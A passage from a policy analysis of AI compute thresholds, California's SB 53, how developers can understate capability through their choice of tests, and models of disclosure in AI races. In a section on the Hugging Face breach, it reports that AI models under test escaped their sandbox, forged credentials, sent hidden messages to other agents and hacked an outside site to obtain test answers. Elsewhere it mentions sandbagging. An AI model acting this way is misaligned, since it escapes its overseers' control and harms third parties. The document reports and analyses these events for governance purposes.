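| Exclude work that only reduces risks to society | Avoids discouraging safety work; a written justification makes it harder to relabel other work as safety |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Covers bought-in services whose compute the developer can't see; documentation limits convenient guesses |
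| Require itemised, auditable reports | Exposes exemptions and estimates that a single total would hide |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Catches a developer that replaces compute with expensive human-written data, or the reverse |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Stops new training methods from making the rules obsolete |

The paper's first principle conflicts with guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Those guidelines count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches. Heim and Koessler recommend the Forum's method, but Casper and colleagues think it would let developers omit a substantial part of their work.

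Their main example is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than 6 million dollars, but the model had learned from a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, whose cost was not in the figure. Counting the full compute is also hard. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats the two models as a single training run, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Adding all of R1's compute to V3's would therefore count the same pre-training twice. An official should add only the compute R1 used beyond that pre-training, and could find that number only in an itemised account.

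Counting everything is also difficult because a company's research on one model usually helps the next, and Casper and colleagues accept that some grey areas will remain. This probably makes itemised reports the most useful of the seven ideas. An authority that can see each item can apply its own rule and change it later without asking for new data.

### Avoidance and false counting

The developer in the example has several ways to get a reported figure below 10^26, and they differ in their legal status and effects.

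The developer could stay below the threshold by training on 34 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion. With the same 20 per cent added for later training, the total is 9.8 × 10^25 operations, and the developer can report it accurately. Heim and Koessler regard compute thresholds as fairly robust to this kind of avoidance, because a developer that cuts compute generally gets a less capable and so less risky model. Their argument is strong for large cuts but weaker for a 15 per cent cut, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the developer makes up for the 15 per cent cut in about a month.

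The developer could also change how it trains or runs the model. If the law counts the compute used to generate training data, the developer can pay people to write the data instead. If the law counts only training compute, the developer can let the finished model spend more time on each answer. These are also real changes, and the reported figure is again accurate, but the model may be just as capable as the one the law would have covered.

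Reporting a false compute total doesn't change the model. Suppose a developer performs 1.15 × 10^26 operations but reports 9.6 × 10^25 to California, leaving out later training that it knows SB 53 counts. Its report is false. If it instead leaves out the compute used to generate data and explains why, it is interpreting an unclear rule, and its interpretation may be right. An official who sees only the total couldn't tell the two cases apart. Checking the total against the developer's chips and electricity use could expose the false count, but would show no discrepancy if a developer had actually kept its compute below the threshold.

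### What firms do at other size thresholds

AI compute thresholds are too new, and compute figures too confidential, to show how often developers deliberately stay below the thresholds. There is much better data on how companies respond to labour and securities laws that apply only above a certain size.

In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and share profits with staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50, which economists call bunching. From this pattern, they estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP in their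 main estimate, and at 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. These estimates assume that firms actually stay small rather than underreport their size.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) questioned that assumption in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. They compared the headcounts that French firms declared with those in payroll records. The drop at 50 was much weaker in the payroll records, which suggests that many firms had kept hiring but declared fewer employees than they had. However, the two sources count part-time and temporary workers differently, which can itself make the drop look weaker. Still, the economic cost of the law looks quite different if much of the apparent avoidance was misreporting.

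American companies faced a similar threshold under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's controls over its accounts. The securities regulator let companies postpone this if their public float, the value of the shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies on either side of the threshold and found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees and reduced the market value of small firms.

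Companies therefore had a reason to keep their float down. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies with an incentive to stay under the line invested less than comparable firms and paid out more cash to shareholders. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings. Investing less and paying out more cash are real changes to the business. The bad news and lower earnings may partly reflect how companies chose to present their results, since both can push down the share price and with it the float. The same threshold led to both real avoidance and strategic reporting, perhaps sometimes in the same company.

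How far this carries over to AI depends on how the cost of crossing the threshold compares with the cost of staying below it. A French firm that hires a fiftieth employee pays for a works council every year but adds only about 2 per cent to its workforce. A developer that gives up a large amount of compute to stay below the threshold may lose customers to a rival, which is likely to cost far more than writing a transparency report. A developer that already has one model above 10^26 takes on few extra duties with a second. The temptation to stay below should be greatest for a company that has never crossed the threshold and would only narrowly exceed it.

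### Capable models below the line

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had usually been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes later training. The figure therefore counts compute in roughly the same way as SB 53.

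The replies to that post show how outsiders estimate training compute. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had used prices and likely profit margins to guess that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26. After Kaplan's article, he concluded that several of those models were probably below 10^26, which would make his earlier figure at least three times too high. He also noted that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26.

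Kaplan attributes the growth in capability mainly to better algorithms. Part of the gain comes after pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Yet their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. The same concern applies to any threshold that counts only some kinds of training.

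California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, and a model trained with less than 10^26 operations doesn't count as one, however capable it is. The quarterly summaries have the same limit, because the California Legislature's digest of the bill describes them as assessments of risk from a developer's internal use of "its frontier models". So on Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside these duties, though Anthropic can still publish reports on them.

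SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic itself, because a company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold. Suppose a company releases five models at 8 × 10^25 FLOP and one at 2 × 10^26. The law covers the company but only one of its six models. If the company had never started training the sixth, the law wouldn't cover it, even if the other five were among the most capable in the world.

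The EU is better placed for now because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models below it. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a given level of capability needs a tenth of the compute after about 15 months, so the lower threshold may not help for long.

Forecasters had expected many models to cross the threshold. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one, and warned that regulators would have to either deal with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028. These kinds of forecasts start from public estimates of the compute used to train existing models. If those estimates are generally too high, and not just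 for Claude, the forecasts are too high as well. Kaplan's statement concerns only one company, so it isn't enough to determine how far off they are.

California's legislators chose this exposure when they narrowed SB 53 to meet its opponents' concerns. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes they made. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but changing them takes new legislation. In November 2026, a state report recommended baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

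### How to recognise avoidance

None of this shows that Anthropic or any other developer kept a model small to escape the law. Developers want to use less compute anyway, because compute is expensive and smaller models are cheaper to run. Efficient training would have brought capable models below 10^26 even if California had never set a threshold there. According to Kaplan's article, many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. This is slight evidence against avoidance, because a company that wanted to use as much compute as possible without having to report would stop just below the threshold.

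An authority could look for bunching just below the threshold, but it will be hard to see. There are perhaps a few dozen models in the world near 10^26 FLOP, compared with thousands of French firms near 50 employees. Suppose an authority knew the exact compute of 30 models, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27. On average, fewer than one would fall in the last 10 per cent below 10^26. Four models there would be suspicious, because chance would produce that less than once in a hundred times. But if the estimates were off by 30 per cent in either direction, the same four models would be scattered over a wide range and the cluster would disappear.

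A change over time would be more convincing evidence of avoidance. If training totals began to cluster below 10^26 operations only after California passed its law, and the cluster moved when the legislature changed the threshold, efficiency would be a poor explanation. An authority could also compare a model with the developer's own practice. Large developers run small experiments to decide how many parameters and tokens to use for a given compute budget. The developer would need to explain why a run stopped well before planned, with no technical fault and a total just under the threshold, or why compute suddenly shifted into a category that the law doesn't count.

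To detect false counting, an authority needs two records of the same quantity, like the declared and payroll headcounts in France. The engineers' logs are the obvious second record, because staff rely on them during the run to manage costs and detect faults. If the logs show 1.15 × 10^26 operations and the report gives 9.6 × 10^25, the itemised account should explain the difference. Internal messages could then show whether the company misunderstood the rule, chose an interpretation it believed was right, or knew the figure was false.

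## Understating capability through the choice of tests

A developer's logs record the compute used to develop a model but not the model's capability, which is measured with tests the developer designs. Several of the developer's choices about those tests can lower the result without making any statement in the report false.

### The model, the date and the tools

The developer first chooses which version of the model to test. Companies train their public versions to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like a failure in a table of scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, includes a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, seemed to do worse than the others on this test because it refused or deflected 30 per cent of the questions. A model that knows the answers to 60 per cent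 of the questions and refuses 30 per cent at random would score 42 per cent. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed one of its danger thresholds, it counts refusals as successes, which would give this model 72 per cent. That score is too high, but it errs on the side of caution.

The date of a test matters because developers keep changing their models. Two outside firms, Irregular and Apollo Research, tested a "near-final, representative" version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so readers have to trust OpenAI that the last changes made little difference. A dispute about Google shows how a developer can rely on an old test instead of running a new one. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep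 Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

In its safety framework, Google promises to run a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but unproven. If the further evaluations were thorough, Google did the testing but failed to publish the results.

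Testers also decide which tools and information a model gets. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model tries to break into copies of free, open-source web applications. OpenAI withheld the source code, although a real attacker could download it. On one biology test, OpenAI switched off web browsing so that the model couldn't look up the answers. That is good practice, but the same model might give users more help with browsing on.

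The software that connects a model to its tools can matter as much as the tools. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86 per cent of the network attack challenges and the older GPT-5.2-thinking solved 100 per cent. But GPT-5.3-Codex ran in OpenAI's own coding program and GPT-5.2-thinking ran in Irregular's, so readers can't tell from the scores which model is the better hacker.

### How long the model may run

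Most tests stop an AI agent once it has used a fixed number of tokens. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how much this cut-off lowers the results. The researchers ran models on tests of hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare, raising the token limit step by step and recording how each model's score changed.

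In AISI's own set of short hacking challenges, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On public software engineering tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent. On one of these tests, scores were still rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report.

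A fixed token budget cuts off the hardest tasks first, because an agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week's work. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model broke in with fewer than 30 million tokens.

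AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, meaning the length of task (in human working time) that it completes 80 per cent of the time. For the current models that are best at hacking, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer's framework required extra safeguards for any model that can do work that takes a human hacker a full day, the developer could accurately report a result well below that threshold by using the smaller budget, or above it by using the larger one.

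The cut-off also makes progress look slower. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so for models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

More tokens don't help on every test. On a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, as in programming and hacking, and it has tested the link with human working time only in those two fields. A small budget can also be a fair choice if no attacker could afford a larger one, although that argument weakens each year as prices fall. Low budgets are common in public evaluations, so a low budget alone is poor evidence that anyone meant to hide something. AISI recommends that evaluators publish the whole curve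 of scores against budgets, which would let readers see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

### Effort, publication and the threshold

A half-hearted test will miss some of what a model can do, even with a generous budget. Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge at its highest reasoning setting, and made it continue when it gave up or asked for a hint. A less persistent tester would have accurately recorded a failure.

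The number of attempts allowed also affects the result. OpenAI counts a simulated network attack as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios under that rule. With a single attempt at each, it might have passed fewer. Outside evaluators can repeat a weak test with more effort, but only if the developer gives them access.

The developer then decides which results to publish. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in its web application test, because of technical problems, and reported a score of 90 per cent. The score on all 40 could have been anywhere from about 77 to 92 per cent, depending on the missing six. OpenAI disclosed the gap, so readers can calculate this range. A developer that wanted a low score could leave out tasks its model solves, just as a developer advertising its model can leave out tasks the model fails.

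Finally, someone has to compare the scores with the developer's own threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety document, defines "High" cybersecurity capability roughly as the ability to remove the obstacles that now keep attackers from operating on a large scale. OpenAI considers passing three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. The company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High, but couldn't rule it out and would treat the model as High. A company that required definitive evidence could have published the same scores and classified the model as below the threshold.

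xAI's framework had a clear number, and the company still found room for interpretation. According to Gallagher, it barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a particular honesty test. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. It argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

All of these are decisions by the developer's staff, and none requires a model built to recognise when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel software was. A model may also underperform of its own accord, which researchers call sandbagging, and a developer can then report the low score in good faith.

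### The incentive not to know

Better testing can hurt a developer by much more than the price of the tests. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes this problem for laws under which a duty to report begins only with a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to do it badly or skip it.

Suppose a finding of dangerous capability would oblige a developer to spend 40 million dollars on safeguards and reports. A thorough test costs 2 million and has a 60 per cent chance of finding the capability. A superficial test costs half a million and has a 10 per cent chance. The developer can expect to spend 26 million dollars if it uses the thorough test and 4.5 million if it uses the superficial one. It doesn't lie in either case, so a larger fine for false reports would not give it a reason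 to test thoroughly.

Developers also have reasons to test thoroughly. An undiscovered capability may cause an accident that costs far more than 40 million dollars, though other people may bear most of that cost. A company that sells coding agents needs to know how good they are, but that gives it no reason to test for skills it doesn't sell, such as designing a virus.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy gave the company an incentive to understate its models' capabilities, because it committed Anthropic to pause development if a model crossed certain thresholds before the matching safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, later wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". According to Gallagher, who quotes the remark, Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable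 judgements. His account is therefore good evidence of the incentive, but not evidence that Anthropic underreported.

Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. Gallagher treats this as a failure of self-regulation. Dropping the commitment should also have reduced the pressure on testers, because a bad result now has less serious consequences for the company. Any policy that attaches serious consequences to test results will also give testers a reason to find nothing.

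Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for assessments, so that a company can't avoid a duty by testing less thoroughly. The EU's duty to run state-of-the-art evaluations is one such requirement. Without such a requirement, California's quarterly summaries of internal risk can only be as good as the assessments that companies choose to make. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports, so that finding a problem would harm a company less.

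### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cybersecurity capability led to what may have been the first public allegation that a developer had breached California's SB 53. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models at that level, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

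OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its view, a model needs these safeguards only if it has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

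Critics disputed both OpenAI's interpretation of the documents and its evidence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently. It added that a company should clarify an unclear rule before a release.

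OpenAI's case is weaker on autonomy. The company admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It was also much less cautious than it was about cybersecurity, where it applied safeguards because it couldn't rule the capability out. For autonomy, it withheld them because its substitute tests hadn't shown the capability. The system card also describes the model's results in simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". An improvement doesn't prove that the model had reached the level of autonomy the framework refers to, but it makes a firm denial harder to defend.

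The allegation is still a dispute about how to interpret the requirements of OpenAI's own framework, and no independent body could settle it before the release. OpenAI publicly gave the model the highest cybersecurity rating it had ever given, and nobody has shown that the company reported a false score.

In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. In November the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety, but does not mention SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex.

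### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. To measure the most they could do, it ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were responsible. A week later it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

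OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more detailed dates. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents, as well as some forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after an outage, security staff opened an incident and closed some of the gaps, but those in charge didn't grasp how significant the team's findings were, and the tests resumed. By 11 July, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July started an investigation, which linked the attack to OpenAI's models a day later.

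California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same words, though New York's law had not yet taken effect. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth could apply, and an incident must meet all three of that category's conditions.

| Condition | Reason to think the breach met it | Reason for doubt |
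|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The models bypassed their restrictions to obtain stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means, without trying to hide it |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour | The test was designed to elicit hacking on a set task, not an attack on an outside company | It happened during a hacking test with the usual filters off |
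| It demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe | The models carried out a real attack without human direction | Damage was limited and far below the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the law has in mind |

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, consider the last condition the hardest to meet. OpenAI's fuller account in August strengthens the case that the first was met, because it describes agents forging administrator credentials and communicating through channels they weren't supposed to use. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further than Arnold and Llerena, reporting that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. That seems too strong, since the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*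 (Pho, 2026) reports that the state nevertheless considered the breach to be below the reporting threshold.

Even a reportable incident would have produced little information, because the notice to California has to include little more than the date and a short summary. The 15-day deadline runs from "discovery", and the date of discovery could be disputed in a case like this one, where one team saw warning signs in late May and the company understood them in July.

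OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report to California, but it told the public within two days of the alert. By then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so silence would have been risky. A developer could more easily stay silent about a breach that the victim never noticed. KQED notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, and that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others doesn't prove they had none. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. The breach also happened during the kind of demanding test that reveals what a model can do, so a developer that tests less thoroughly is less likely to have such an incident to report.

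OpenAI locked away the research model, paused some of its training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

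California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without necessary safeguards, and that the full extent of its violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that its own investigation has been extensive and transparent. No court has ruled on the claims.

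The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model attacked three organisations during testing. In October the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information about the incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

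The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales. The legal basis is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument will be harder to make for the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI never intended to put the prototype on the market.

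## What reports reveal to rivals

Competitors read whatever a developer publishes about its models, so the developer has a reason to hide its progress even when reporting it would trigger no legal duty. Sometimes the developer also has a reason to exaggerate its progress.

### What a competitor learns

A published result shows a competitor that something can be done, so the competitor can pursue the same goal with less fear of wasting money. Details of the method save it time. The competitor can also use the result to judge how far ahead or behind it is, and a firm that learns it is a month behind will probably act differently from one that learns it is two years behind.

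Helping rivals copy a method is an ordinary proprietary cost of reporting, and developers have more reason to avoid it when the prize for winning is large. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that make breakthroughs on the way to a final product. It finds that excessive rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing these breakthroughs, which slows innovation overall. When a report reveals a firm's position in the race, the effect is harder to predict because it depends on how the competitor responds.

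### How information changes a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

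A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, the model gives these levels of safety in equilibrium, where neither team gains by changing its choice (s can't exceed 1):

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, both choose s = μ ÷ 2e.
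- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x ÷ (1 + e).
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ ÷ e, where Δ is its lead.

With full information and an enmity of 1, a leader 0.8 ahead accepts a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If it is only 0.2 ahead, it accepts an 80 per cent risk, because a more careful leader would tempt its rival to overtake it by skimping on safety. The table applies the formulas to two teams.

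| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, since a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less to gain from taking risks. But developers already know a good deal about themselves, so comparing the last two columns is more useful for reporting. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When they know both, the leader takes big risks whenever the race is close, even if both teams are strong. When μ is high, close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so publishing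 capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the second row, where enmity and μ are both low, publishing makes the race safer.

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states again trade safety for speed, but a lead only improves the chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is:

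chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead)).

A state's chance of winning the race depends on its lead, which is the difference between the two states' scores, and on decisiveness (m), which is how much that lead matters relative to luck. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning if m is 1 and a 95 per cent chance if m is 10. In a simulation with high enmity, the race was safer when both states knew both capabilities if m was below about 6, and safer when each knew only its own if m was higher. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a state's chances less, so two states that know they are close can be careful without giving up much chance of winning.

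Better information lowers the risk when rivals learn that the gap between them is wide, or when luck matters a great deal. It raises the risk when two hostile rivals learn that they are nearly level and that a small lead would settle the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that racers who expect fast, predictable progress probably also believe that a small lead would settle it. American physicists published freely on nuclear fission while a bomb seemed remote, and began to conceal their results around 1940, when it started to look achievable. Many AI developers now expect fast progress, so the case for secrecy between them is stronger than it was a few years ago.

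Secrecy can also be dangerous. The United States hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Neither model includes a regulator that could use a report to stop an unsafe project, and both assume that the racers can't agree to slow down, though these possibilities matter for AI reporting.

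In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous, and find that both sides then take less care, whatever they know about each other. The Hugging Face breach suggests that this version fits AI better, because most of the attack came from a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

### When a claim deters and when it provokes

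A developer may also want its rivals to think it is further ahead than it is. Suppose firm A announces its next model is three months further along than outsiders believed. Firm B is competing with A for a market worth $100 million to whichever firm gets there first. B can quit at no cost, carry on for $8 million, or speed up for $50 million and gain six months.

B's chance of winning follows the same kind of curve as in the model with luck. It is 50 per cent if the firms are level, 27 per cent if B is three months behind, 12 per cent at six months behind and 5 per cent at nine. It rises to 73 per cent if B is three months ahead and 88 per cent if B is six months ahead. The table gives B's expected profit in millions of dollars if it believes the claim, first if B had thought it was level with A and then if it had thought it was six months behind.

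| What B believes | Quit | Carry on | Sprint | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with A (before the claim) | 0 | 42 | 38 | Carry on |
| Three months behind (after the claim) | 0 | 19 | 23 | Sprint |
| Six months behind (before the claim) | 0 | 4 | 0 | Carry on |
| Nine months behind (after the claim) | 0 | −3 | −23 | Quit |

The same announcement drives the distant rival out and makes the close one speed up. If the claim was a bluff and A doesn't respond, A's true chance of winning rises from 88 to 100 per cent against the distant rival. Against the close one it falls from 50 to 12 per cent, because B was in fact level with A and has now gained six months. A public claim reaches both kinds of rival, so a bluff is most attractive to a firm with no close competitor. If B speeds up by skipping safety tests, other people bear part of the risk.

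*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, has a similar pattern. A laggard that is not very capable waits to deploy a risky technology until it has caught up, while a capable and very hostile laggard is more willing to deploy it early.

In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried a bluff of this kind when he declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The United States built missiles faster instead, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its claims.

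That is doubtful, because the Soviet Union did prove its lead in satellites by launching Sputnik the same month. The United States responded by speeding up, and launched its own satellite four months later. Like the close rival in the example, it had the means to catch up, so even a proven lead gave it a reason to sprint.

### When rivals believe a claim

*Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) explains how a true disclosure can make a rival quit. Two firms are developing a product in two stages. The leader has finished the first stage and knows how good its result is. It then decides whether to pay for the second stage and whether to publish the result. A firm that planned to drop the project wouldn't pay even the small cost of publishing, so publishing signals that the leader will continue, which can make the follower quit. But publishing also lets the follower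 copy part of the leader's advantage.

Suppose the second stage costs 0.5, each firm keeps 70 per cent of its product's value if both finish, and a disclosure lets the follower close half of the gap. Solving Gill's model with these numbers shows how a follower with a result of 0.3 would behave:

- If the leader publishes nothing, the follower continues, because the leader may have given up.
- If the leader publishes a result of 0.4, the follower improves to 0.35. It needs about 0.43 to make a profit against a leader that is sure to continue, so it quits.
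- If the leader published a result of 0.8, the follower would improve to 0.55 and continue.

The leader does best to drop the project if its result is below about 0.21, publish a result between 0.21 and 0.61, and keep anything better secret. The pattern is different at other costs. In the published version of the paper, Gill (2008) finds that when development costs are low, the leader can deter its rival without disclosing anything. So an AI developer's published results may be a poor guide to its best ones, even if they are all true.

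Gill assumes that firms can't publish false results, so the model doesn't cover bluffs. Economists have studied bluffs mostly in the software industry, where "vaporware" means a product that a company announces but doesn't have. *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* (Haan, 2003) shows that false announcements can persist even when competitors expect some of them. Competitors don't know whether the company has a product, and ignoring every announcement would be a mistake because some are true.

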